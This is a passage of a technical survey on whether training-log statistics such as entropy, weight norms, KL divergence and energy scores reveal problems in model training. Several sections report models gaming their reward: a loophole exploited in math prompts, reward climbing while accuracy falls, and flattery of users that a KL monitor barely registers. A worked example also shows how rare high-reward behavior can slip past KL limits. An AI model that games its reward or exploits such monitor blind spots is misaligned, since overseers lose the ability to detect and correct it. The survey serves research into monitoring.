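Karlov and Kravatskiy first tried the method on signals of known dimension. The estimated dimension was 1.11 for four tones that repeat together because they are multiples of one basic frequency, and 3.92 for four tones with unrelated frequencies. They also trained five recurrent networks, whose state feeds back into itself, to trace a figure eight repeatedly. The estimate from a single neuron's activation was between 3.56 and 5.07 before training and between 1.08 and 1.13 afterward. A check of all 256 neurons confirmed that the whole state nearly repeated in every network. In other recurrent networks, the estimate was a poor measure of the number of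 independent tones, averaging 6.4 for three tones and 5.6 for four.

The method's mathematics assumes a system that keeps returning to the same states, but a training run may pass through each region only once. Karlov and Kravatskiy therefore check the estimate from training logs against other measurements.

### Frozen layers and loss spikes

In one set of experiments, they changed the training procedure partway through and checked whether the change showed up in the log of the weight norm. Their alarm rule, fitted on a small image classifier, goes off when the median estimate in the latest two windows is more than 8.83% below the median in the previous three. In one run, they stopped updating the weights in every layer except the last. The median fell 12.8%, from 4.31 to 3.76, and set off the alarm.

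They then applied the rule unchanged to ResNet-18, a larger image classifier. Freezing its feature extractor (everything before the final classification layer) lowered the estimate by 28% in networks that started from random weights and 31% in pretrained ones. The rule detected all six freezes without a false alarm. It missed learning-rate cuts and pruning, which permanently sets some weights to zero.

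A drop in the estimate does not show what caused it. In the small classifier, both freezing and moderate pruning lowered the estimate. Freezing also concentrated the weight updates, reducing their effective number of directions by 44%. After Karlov and Kravatskiy pruned half the weights, that number rose by 15%. It rose by 40% in runs they left alone, so pruning may have limited an increase that would have happened anyway, but the updates did not become more concentrated.

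Simpler statistics often worked better. On the small classifier, the dimension rule detected 27 of 28 strong interventions with no false alarms, after a median delay of 1,000 updates. A rule based on the average step-to-step change in the weight norm matched this result with half the median delay. When the interventions came at varying times, the simpler rule detected all 30 with no false alarms, while the dimension rule detected 19 and raised false alarms in five of ten runs without an intervention.

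Loss spikes gave a similar result. When a small transformer learns to add numbers modulo 97, its loss sometimes jumps suddenly. Karlov and Kravatskiy chose thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on another, counting a warning if it came within the 500 updates before a spike:

| Statistic | Spikes detected in advance | False alarms per 10,000 updates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension estimate of the loss | 22 of 23 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
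| Roughness of the loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Lowest recent loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Log of the summed exponentials of the logits | 20 of 23 | 1.91 | 0.827 |
| Largest attention score | 4 of 23 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

Roughness is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss, divided by the standard deviation of log loss. The log of the summed exponentials is the negative of the energy score. Measuring this quantity or the largest attention score requires access to the model's internal computations, yet both gave less warning than the loss curve, which every training program already records.

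### A loss that improved while the decoder changed

The experiment closest to the customer-service dashboard used a text autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a short vector, the latent code, and its decoder reconstructs the sentence one word at a time from that code and the preceding words. The decoder can predict each word fairly well from the preceding words alone, so the reconstruction loss can be low even if the code contains almost nothing about the sentence.

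Karlov and Kravatskiy trained copies of the same model with a weaker or stronger penalty on the KL divergence between the codes' distribution and a fixed one. They measured how much information the code held about the sentence, and how much the decoder's predictions changed when it received the code of a different sentence:

| Training setting | Information in the code (nats) | Effect of swapping codes (nats) |
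|---|---|---|
| Weaker penalty | 5.545 | 2.087 |
| Stronger penalty | 0.327 | 0.021 |
| Stronger penalty with an allowance | 3.934 | 0.599 |

The allowance lets each entry of the code hold some information before the penalty grows. The first figure, 5.545, is the highest value this measure can reach, the logarithm of the 256 test sentences. So the code was practically enough to identify its sentence under the weaker penalty, but swapping it for another sentence's code made almost no difference under the stronger one.

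Reconstruction loss fell over training in all three settings, so an engineer watching only its level would have seen steady improvement. But the dimension estimate from the same loss curve was about half as high under the stronger penalty as under the weaker one, and the allowance raised it again by roughly 20% to 40%. Training directly lowers the reconstruction loss, whatever happens to the code, but it does not directly optimize the pattern of the loss's fluctuations, where the change was visible.

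The standard deviation of the loss also fell in every repeat, so a much simpler statistic would have shown a difference too. The drop in the dimension estimate was less consistent when Karlov and Kravatskiy used the loss on training batches instead of a fixed set of sentences. They also tried using the estimate to decide when to test the code directly as the penalty rose and fell. With up to 12 extra tests per run, tests timed this way found 28 of 41 losses and recoveries of information, while tests at regular intervals found 38.

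A log can also help predict how well a model will perform a task. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained 29 variants of an encoder on unlabeled images of handwritten digits and chose the one whose gradient norm had the highest dimension estimate late in training. A simple classifier built on the chosen encoder was on average 0.41 percentage points less accurate than the best available, compared with 5.47 points for a random choice.

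### Known tasks and unrewarded statistics

All of these successes relied on knowing the task and the training method. The perceptron equations require knowing the teacher and the learning rule, and the reference curves require smaller runs with matching settings. Karlov and Kravatskiy used earlier runs of the kind they wanted to monitor to choose their thresholds and often the log itself. When they applied a dimension rule fitted on one digit-recognition network to ten other settings, it detected only 26 of 87 interventions. A statistic may clearly show a change that engineers expect and know how to look for, but miss an unfamiliar one.

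The training objective also had no term for keeping these statistics in a normal range. Without such a term, even reward hacking can leave a trace. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The training reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. Without the loophole, the model's score peaked at 0.505 and then fell to zero after two passes through the data. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of weight change by step 20 with the direction by step 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it. This comparison requires saved copies of the weights, so an ordinary log would not be enough.

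The reward curve gave no such warning, because training was pushing it up. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. A quantity that training penalizes, such as KL divergence, can also be uninformative. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can exploit a flaw in its reward, for example by flattering the user, while barely changing the overall KL divergence.

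In one experiment, Karlov and Kravatskiy trained on a quantity they also used as a metric. They penalized a simulated walking robot for abrupt changes in its motor commands, varying the strength of the penalty, and then tested which of the resulting controllers coped best with delayed and noisy motors. Controllers picked at random from those that walked well under normal conditions completed 91% of their trials, while the ones with the smoothest commands completed 47.5%.

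## Entropy, norm and KL divergence held fixed by the training method

Like the smoothness penalty on the walking robot, many standard training methods hold a metric such as entropy, activation norm or KL divergence near a chosen value while the model learns its task. Engineers do this for reasons unrelated to monitoring, but the metric then mostly reflects the value they chose.

### An automatic temperature

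Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, worked on robots that learn by trial and error. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains a policy, which is the network that chooses the robot's actions. At each step the policy earns

r + α·H

where r is the task reward, H is the entropy of its choice of action, and α is a coefficient they call the temperature (unrelated to the temperature in the energy score). The bonus keeps the policy trying new actions.

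A fixed α is hard to choose, because rewards differ in size between tasks and grow as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore choose a target H̄ for the average entropy and let the training program adjust α:

α ← α − λ(H − H̄)

Here λ is a small step size. If the target is 1.0, the current entropy is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, α rises by 0.02, so the next updates favor randomness slightly more. If entropy is above the target, α falls and the task reward counts for more. The target is formally only a minimum, but the task reward pushes the policy toward certainty, so entropy should usually sit at that minimum.

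The rule controls only the average entropy across the situations the policy meets. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted this because a robot should explore where the best action is unclear and act decisively where it is obvious. But it also means the policy can change a lot while its average entropy stays the same. For example, if a policy meets flat ground and slopes equally often, with an entropy of 0.2 on flat ground and 1.2 on slopes, its average is 0.7. Swapping the two values gives the same average.

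With soft actor-critic, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours and roughly 400 attempts. Although it had practiced only on flat ground, it could also climb a slope, push through a pile of wooden blocks and go down stairs. A robotic hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours using only camera images. In a log of such a run, the average entropy would approach its target and stay there, whatever skill the robot was learning.

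Once entropy is at its target, α is more informative to log than entropy. A rising α means that the task reward favors a more deterministic policy more strongly, so training needs a larger entropy bonus to keep entropy at the target.

*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) still uses this method, in this case to run a chip factory. It sets the target to a fraction of the largest possible entropy and compares two fractions, 0.98 and 0.5. With ten possible actions, these would give targets of 2.26 and 1.15. The agent with the higher target did better on all three measures of factory performance, including throughput. The level at which entropy settles can therefore matter a great deal, but the engineers know it in advance because they set it.

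### Why entropy falls when reasoning models train

Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a model with low entropy, and training lowers it further. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) attribute this drop to a correlation between an action's probability and its score relative to the alternatives.

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, its entropy is 0.325. An update that raises the likely token's probability to 0.95 lowers entropy to 0.199, while an update that raises the unlikely token's to 0.15 increases entropy to 0.423. The model samples the likely token nine times as often, so if it is already fairly good at the task, most of the tokens that earn a reward are likely ones.

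Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *STARE* that the effects would cancel on average if reward were unrelated to a token's probability. They also show that the process reinforces itself, because as the distribution narrows, the model samples fewer of the unlikely tokens that could widen it again.

Rounding can also cause some of the fall in entropy. GRPO and related methods limit how far one update can move a token's probability, using the ratio of the new probability to the old. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds the logarithms of these probabilities to a 16-bit format, which biases the ratio upward. Increases in probability then reach their limit too early and decreases too late, which makes it harder for training to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, and entropy falls faster. Entropy could therefore collapse in one run and not in another because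 the two used different number formats.

### Steady entropy and rising accuracy

When entropy is low, a model's attempts at a problem are nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Developers have therefore added controllers much like the one in soft actor-critic. Some, such as the one in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), adjust an entropy bonus automatically.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, use proportional-integral control, a method from engineering that responds both to the current error and to the sum of past errors. If Hₜ is the entropy at training step t and H* is the target, the controller computes

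αₜ = Kₚ(Hₜ − H*) + Kᵢ Σₖ₌₁ᵗ⁻¹ (Hₖ − H*)

It then multiplies the weight of high-probability tokens by 1 + αₜ in successful answers and by 1 − αₜ in unsuccessful ones. In the experiments, the target entropy H* is 0.1, Kₚ is 1 and Kᵢ is 0.01. If entropy is 0.15 and past errors add up to zero, αₜ is 0.05. Training then reinforces these tokens 5% more in successful answers and penalizes them 5% less in unsuccessful ones, and both changes lower entropy. If entropy is below the target, both adjustments reverse.

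Yang and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over six sets of math problems. Entropy stayed near 0.1 throughout training while accuracy rose from 45.5% to 58.7%. Ordinary GRPO reached 55.2%, and its entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps. Someone who saw only the entropy curves would think the GRPO model had changed far more, even though its accuracy improved less.

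Luo and colleagues report the longest run, at 5,000 steps. Their controller gives 10% more weight to the most surprising tenth of tokens in successful answers, but only when the average entropy of a batch falls below 0.3. With it, a 7-billion-parameter math model kept its entropy near 0.3 while its accuracy kept rising on problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Without the controller, their version of GRPO brought entropy close to zero within the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy leveled off at about the same time. The final scores on the 2024 problems were 44.2% with the controller and 37.1% without it.

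The controlled model's responses also changed, without requiring a change in average entropy. They grew longer over training, and in a comparison on a larger model, training with the controller produced more words of reflection and self-correction than training with GRPO.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, varied the target itself. At every update they add a small number of correct answers sampled at a higher softmax temperature when entropy is too low, or a lower one when it is too high. The temperature is 1 plus the gap between target and current entropy, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four different targets and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks:

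| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | not controlled | 32.6% |
| GRPO | falls steadily | 51.6% |
| Target 0.25 | held near target | 53.0% |
| Target 0.50 | held near target | 54.8% |
| Target 0.75 | held near target | 53.5% |
| Target 1.00 | held near target | 53.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by at least 19 points in every case. Quadrupling the entropy target from 0.25 to 1.00 changed the result by 0.1 points, and results at the best and worst targets differed by less than two points. In this experiment, entropy was a poor guide to how much the model had learned. These studies measured accuracy in mathematics and did not look for unwanted behavior, so they show that a model can change greatly while its entropy stays steady, but not which harmful changes could happen this way.

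### What an entropy curve can still reveal

Entropy is more informative when the training method fails to control it. Wang and colleagues found that some attempts to prevent entropy collapse made entropy rise sharply, while training became unstable and reward fell. For instance, raising the coefficient of a plain entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered average accuracy from 51.7% to 47.2%.

The collapse in entropy under GRPO also accompanied a drop in the share of problems the model could solve over many attempts, which single-attempt accuracy did not show. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,024 attempts at each of the 2024 AIME problems, the original model solved 80.0% of them at least once. After GRPO it solved 73.3%, although its accuracy on a single attempt had more than doubled. With controlled entropy it solved 86.7%.

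Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy throughout training predicts test accuracy better than its final value does. They summed the entropy at every step up to a checkpoint, and this total correlated positively with test accuracy. Runs whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse than runs whose entropy stayed steady, while runs that differed only in the last few steps had about the same accuracy. Logging entropy throughout training is therefore useful even if the final value is nearly useless.

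More entropy is not always better, despite the correlation. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) changed the weights of successful and unsuccessful answers separately. One change raised both entropy and accuracy, while another lowered entropy and still improved accuracy. A uniform entropy bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy. The same change in entropy could accompany different outcomes, depending on which tokens had become more or less certain.

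*Guided-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. It uses an entropy threshold to limit when its controller intervenes. Entropy finished well above its starting level without the threshold, but stayed lower and within a fairly narrow band with it. The higher-entropy model did not solve a larger share of problems when given several attempts. *Guided-RLVR* concludes that entropy curves alone do not show how the variety or correctness of a model's reasoning changes.

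### Activations with a fixed length

Entropy control works through feedback, so the measured entropy still fluctuates around its target. Some architectures fix the norm exactly. In *nGPT* (2024), a transformer variant, every embedding, every activation in the residual stream, and every vector that makes up a weight matrix has length one.

Suppose h is the current activation and hₐ is the output of the next block, also scaled to length one. The network moves h part of the way toward hₐ and then divides the result by its length:

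h ← Norm(h + a(hₐ − h))

The step size a is learned separately for each entry. If h = (1, 0), hₐ = (0, 1) and a = 0.2 for both entries, the network first computes (0.8, 0.2), which has length 0.825, and then scales it to (0.970, 0.243), which has length 1. The activation has turned by 14 degrees, but its norm is unchanged.

A norm monitor on this stream therefore reads 1 for every token in every layer, whether the model is untrained, well trained or producing nonsense. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, trained such models with up to 30 billion parameters, and the norm stayed constant throughout training. The largest used about half as much training data as an unnormalized model of the same design to reach the same loss on held-out text.

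Measuring the norm can still catch programming errors. Loshchilov and Ginsburg warn of a common bug in training on many processors, where the code normalizes the model's copy of the weights but not the copy that the optimizer updates. A norm of 1.3 where the design requires 1 would reveal this bug, but the measurement would not help distinguish one trained model from another.

An observer can learn more by measuring the vector just before the final division. If a is the same for all entries and θ is the angle between h and hₐ, then

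length² = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − cos θ)

In the example, a length of 0.825 implies an angle of 90 degrees between the block's output and the current activation. If the two pointed the same way, the length would be 1. The discarded length therefore reflects the angle between each block's output and the current activation, but not the directions in which they point, since rotating both vectors together leaves the angle unchanged.

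The training method also fixes the length of each weight vector, so training can change only its direction. The weight-norm log that Karlov and Kravatskiy used to detect frozen layers would therefore stay constant for these weights, even as they changed. A log of the angles by which updates turn the vectors would show the changes, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg already compute these angles to stop single updates from turning a vector too far.

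Information about scale also reappears elsewhere in the network. When the final activation and the output vectors all have length one, their dot products lie between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, using these dot products as logits would limit every token's probability to at most 0.0074%. The model therefore multiplies each dot product by a learned scale. The scale must be about 11.5 to give a token with a dot product of 1 a probability of one half when all other tokens have a dot product of 0.

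Loshchilov and Ginsburg examined these scales in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. After a short initial phase, the average scale grew with the logarithm of training time. They noticed the growth because it also enlarges the gradients that reach the rest of the network, an effect their new training method removes. The model's confidence can therefore change throughout training even though no activation norm can. In a standard transformer, the lengths of the output matrix's rows play the same role, so they can be worth tracking in either design.

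### What a KL penalty controls

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. That reward model always has errors, so developers commonly add a KL penalty and train the language model π to maximize

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where U is the reward, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Many set-ups also adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe.

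Holding the divergence down limits how far the model can move but does not choose the direction. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, gives the best solution to this objective as

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(U(x)/β) / Z

where x is an output and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model is equally likely to write two replies, one honest and one flattering. If the reward model scores the flattering reply one point higher, the trained model will be e² or about 7.4 times as likely to write it. The penalty treats the two replies alike, so any error in the reward passes straight into the model's preference between them.

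### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a tight KL limit at least guarantees that a flawed reward does little damage. They write the reward as

U = V + X

where V is the output's true usefulness and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how often the reference model produces outputs with extremely large errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

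e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

This means the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. A distribution that does not meet this condition is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues first prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q, any average M, however large, and any divergence ε, however small, there is a distribution P with an average above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε. A further theorem extends this to language models. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, another model can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, without being any more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it.

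For example, suppose the error X satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t² for all t ≥ 1 and is independent of usefulness, which averages zero. For some small δ, the new model answers exactly as the reference does with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise draws an answer from those whose error exceeds 1/δ².

The average reward is greater than 1/δ. At least a fraction δ of the answers have an error above 1/δ², and these contribute more than δ · 1/δ² = 1/δ to the average. The other errors are positive, so they only increase it.

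For the divergence, note that the reference model produces an error above 1/δ² with probability δ⁴. A model that wrote only such answers would make each of them 1/δ⁴ times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference would be ln(1/δ⁴) = 4 ln(1/δ). The new model mixes a share δ of that model with a share 1 − δ of the reference itself. The KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of its parts, and the reference's divergence from itself is zero. Therefore

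KL(P‖Q) ≤ 4δ ln(1/δ)

| Share of changed answers (δ) | Error in those answers | Average reward | KL divergence (nats per answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 100 | at least 10 | at most 0.921 |
| 0.01 | above 10,000 | at least 100 | at most 0.184 |
| 0.001 | above 1,000,000 | at least 1,000 | at most 0.028 |
| 0.0001 | above 100,000,000 | at least 10,000 | at most 0.004 |

From each row to the next, the reward grows tenfold and the divergence shrinks. Average usefulness stays the same because the answers are chosen by an error that is independent of usefulness. Teams often plot KL divergence per token, and if every answer has 500 tokens, the divergence in the second row is less than 0.0004 nats per token.

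By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two models is at most √(KL/2). For 0.184 nats this is 0.30, so no kind of answer can become more than 30 percentage points more common. In the example, the actual change is about one point. The KL limit therefore restricts how often the model behaves differently, but not how extreme the reward is when it does.

Reading the answers would be a better check than the KL curve if readers can recognize the faulty ones. At δ = 0.01, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer. At δ = 0.001, the same chance requires about 3,000 answers. Sorting answers by reward would be quicker, since the changed ones have much higher rewards than the rest.

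### When a KL limit works

When the error has light tails, a small KL divergence limits how far the average error can rise. For example, if the error X follows P(X > t) = e^(−t), its average is 1, and a divergence of 0.184 nats can raise that average to at most 1.74, while 0.028 nats can raise it to at most 1.25. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed errors in general, the possible increase shrinks to zero as the divergence does. They also prove that if error and usefulness are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best model more and more useful.

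Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and for the larger model also 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The reward distributions looked light-tailed, though the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also suggested light tails. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

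This is good evidence that current reward models do not behave like the 1/t² example, although testing two models with an incomplete search cannot rule out rarer extremes. Light tails in the reward as a whole strongly suggest light tails in its error, but Kwa and colleagues could not measure the error directly.

The reassuring theorem from Kwa and colleagues also assumes that error is independent of usefulness, which they think is false for real reward models. In one of their counterexamples, which has only light tails, usefulness follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 where usefulness lies between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. An answer that scores above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to have ordinary usefulness and a large error as to be extraordinarily useful. Selecting for higher scores therefore yields a usefulness of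 at most 1, however high the scores climb. They suggest that this general kind of dependence explains earlier experiments in which usefulness fell as optimization continued.

A reward with an upper limit rules out the runaway growth in the table. Programs that mark math answers right or wrong give such rewards, since no answer can earn more than 1. The model's behavior can still change completely at a moderate divergence. If the reference model exploits a loophole in 1% of its answers, a model that exploits it every time and otherwise writes in the same way has a divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats per answer. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token. Whether this looks unusual depends on how much divergence ordinary learning produces.

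Clipping an unbounded reward is not always safe either. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true objective is heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would leave the agent with no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Later replies

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) accepts the KL result and proposes a different penalty, the Rényi divergence of an order above 1. For order 2 it is

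ln Σₓ P(x)² / Q(x)

The Rényi divergence squares P, which makes it far more sensitive than the KL divergence to outputs that used to be very rare. In the worked example it is about 9.2 at δ = 0.01 and 13.8 at δ = 0.001, so it rises while the KL divergence falls. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence prevents unbounded growth in reward for a class of tails that includes e^(−√t), which is heavy enough for the KL theorem to apply. The proof does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t². Even so, monitoring the Rényi divergence would have caught the model that monitoring the KL divergence missed.

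KL limits often help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models with and without a KL penalty. The penalty produced a much better result with an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary with one designed to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. In that second case, a high KL divergence would not indicate a problem, so its normal range depends on the reward as well as on the model. The Skywork developers dropped their KL penalty because it held back improvement late in training. Without the penalty, the training method no longer restricts KL divergence.

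Some developers periodically replace the reference copy with the current model. In theory, doing this k times should lead to the same model as a single run with the penalty reduced to β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the reward model's scores were similar, but the true reward, which was not used in training, was significantly higher with the replacements. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes. Each replacement also resets the measured KL divergence to zero, however far the model has moved from the original, so a team that wants to know the total distance has to keep the first copy and compare the model with it.

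## Entropy and energy scores as error detectors

Entropy and energy scores might each reveal that a model is making mistakes when no controller holds either one at a target. Researchers have mostly tested this on finished models that were not trained to satisfy the detector. These are favorable conditions for the scores, and the results still vary greatly between models and tasks.

### Estimating accuracy from entropy

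Companies that run language models often pay for a second model to grade a sample of the responses, because grading all of them would usually cost too much. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested whether entropy could provide a cheaper estimate. The method needs only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which many services can return along with the text. Using the whole vocabulary made little difference.

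They first compute the entropy at each token, which gives a list as long as the response, and then reduce the response to 17 numbers. Eleven of these describe the list of entropies: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, sum, five percentiles, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). The other six summarize the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually chose. A small classifier turns the numbers into an estimated probability P̂(x) that response x is correct. The estimated accuracy for a group D of responses is the average:

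Â(D) = (1/|D|) Σ P̂(x)

If three responses get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the estimated accuracy of the group is 60%.

No single summary statistic was reliably the best. On a set of competition math problems, the tenth percentile of entropy identified wrong answers from Phi-3.5-mini with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the mean. For GPT-OSS 20B, the sum was best, at 0.91, and the tenth percentile reached only 0.73. Results could also differ between closely related models, with the sum reaching 0.93 for Qwen3 4B but 0.60 for Qwen3 8B on the same problems.

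In their first experiment, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used ten sets of math and science problems and nine open models with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a separate classifier on one to four of the problem sets and used it to estimate the model's accuracy on the rest. The estimates were best for Phi-3.5-mini with one easy and one very hard training set. They were off by 3 percentage points on average across the other eight sets, and their correlation with the true accuracies was 0.99. For GPT-OSS, the average error was 15 points and the correlation was 0.83. Using two training sets of medium difficulty raised the GPT-OSS correlation to 0.94 but also increased the average error to 19 points. The estimates can therefore rank the problem sets well even when they are far from the true accuracies.

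An estimate for a group can also be accurate when the estimates for single responses are useless. Suppose the classifier gives each of 1,000 responses a 70% chance of being correct, and 700 of them are. The group estimate is exact, but the AUROC for single responses is 0.5, no better than chance. In the experiments, the error of the group estimate had almost no relationship with the AUROC for single responses. A company could therefore use entropy to learn that its model does badly on chemistry questions without learning which answers are wrong.

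The choice of training problems mattered more than the choice of classifier. Depending on the model, the median error was 20 to 27 points with one training set and 6 to 16 points with four. The worst combinations of training sets contained only hard problems, which provide few correct answers with low entropy. A threshold on the highest entropy in each response had an overall median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier used in the main test.

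### Where the entropy estimates failed

The second experiment was closer to the customer-service dashboard. It used about 1,300 conversation turns based on real user requests in 11 categories, with a judge model scoring each response from 1 to 10. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on ten categories at a time and predicted the average score in the remaining one. The table compares the correlations from both experiments, using the easy and very hard training sets for the first:

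| Model | Correlation on problem sets | Correlation on conversations | 95% interval for conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.38 | −0.28 to 0.80 |
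| Qwen3 4B | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.98 | −0.22 | −0.72 to 0.44 |

The method worked for four of the nine models. For each of the other five, the interval includes zero, so the data do not establish a relationship. With only 11 categories, even the successful correlations are uncertain. Success on the problem sets did not reliably predict success here, since the smaller Ministral model's correlation fell from 0.98 to −0.22. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why models differ so much. Response length does not account for the successes. Length alone gave a correlation of only 0.13 for Phi-3.5-mini, and adding it to the entropy numbers changed the results little for any of the four successful models.

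The relationship between entropy and performance also changed between the experiments. Wrong answers to math problems tended to have higher entropy, but in the conversations, the four successful models scored higher in the categories where their mean entropy was higher, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.94. This is possibly because tasks such as creative writing allow many good continuations. A high-entropy alarm that worked on math problems could flag the wrong categories in the conversations.

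Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes, because a new temperature or answer format can shift entropy without changing what the model can do. Fine-tuning is a larger change, and they did not test whether a classifier trained before fine-tuning still works afterward. The differences between Qwen3 4B and 8B suggest that we should not assume it does.

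### What the shape of the distribution adds

Averaging entropy over an answer can hide a short burst of uncertainty, such as when a model invents a date in an otherwise routine sentence. Suppose two answers have ten tokens each. In the first, every token has an entropy of 0.2. In the second, nine tokens have an entropy of 0.05 and one has 1.55. Both means are 0.2, but only the second answer contains a high-entropy token.

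Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use this difference to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They collect the token entropies from answers known to be correct and define F(z) as the share of those tokens with an entropy of at most z. Their Calibrated Entropy Score for a new answer is

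CES = √(F(mean entropy) · F(maximum entropy))

If F(0.2) is 0.70 and F(1.55) is 0.99, the first answer scores √(0.70 · 0.70) = 0.70 and the second √(0.70 · 0.99) = 0.83. A high score suggests a hallucination. Using F also puts the scores of different models on the same 0-to-1 scale.

Developers can estimate F without labels by pooling all answers, correct or not. If a fraction γ of the pooled tokens are hallucinated, the pool's entropy distribution differs from F by at most γ at any point. In the experiments, the version without labels did about as well as the version with them.

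Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 model-dataset pairs. The entropy distributions of correct and hallucinated answers differed significantly in 72 pairs. Subtracting each distribution's mean made the difference significant in all 80. This shows that hallucination does more than raise every entropy by the same amount, though a uniform shift was already unlikely because entropy cannot fall below zero. The differences were small. In the median pair, the shares of tokens below any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points.

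The extra information improved the score's error detection only slightly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across the eight datasets and averaged 0.665, compared with 0.660 for mean entropy alone. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 0.678 and 0.674. The score was still competitive with methods that need several answers to each question. Its average rank among 17 methods was 6.29, close to the best average of 6.16. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to estimate F and to measure AUROC, so performance on new answers could be somewhat lower.

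They also prove that the error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, provided token entropies are independent of one another and hallucinated answers have a higher mean and maximum. The guarantee is weak at practical lengths, however. If a response has m tokens and the vocabulary has d, their bound on the false-alarm rate is

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²)

where μ₀ is the normal mean entropy and μ is a value above it that helps set the threshold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a gap of 0.1 nats, the bound falls to 5% only at about 20,000 tokens. If the detector uses just the 20 most likely tokens, it takes about 1,300. The answers in the experiments had at most 256. The detector can work better than its guarantee, but at these lengths the evidence for it is the measured AUROC rather than the theorem.

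### Confident errors from ordinary training

No entropy test can work if correct and hallucinated answers have the same entropy distribution. Villani and colleagues mention training on incorrect data as one possible cause. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with error-free training data.

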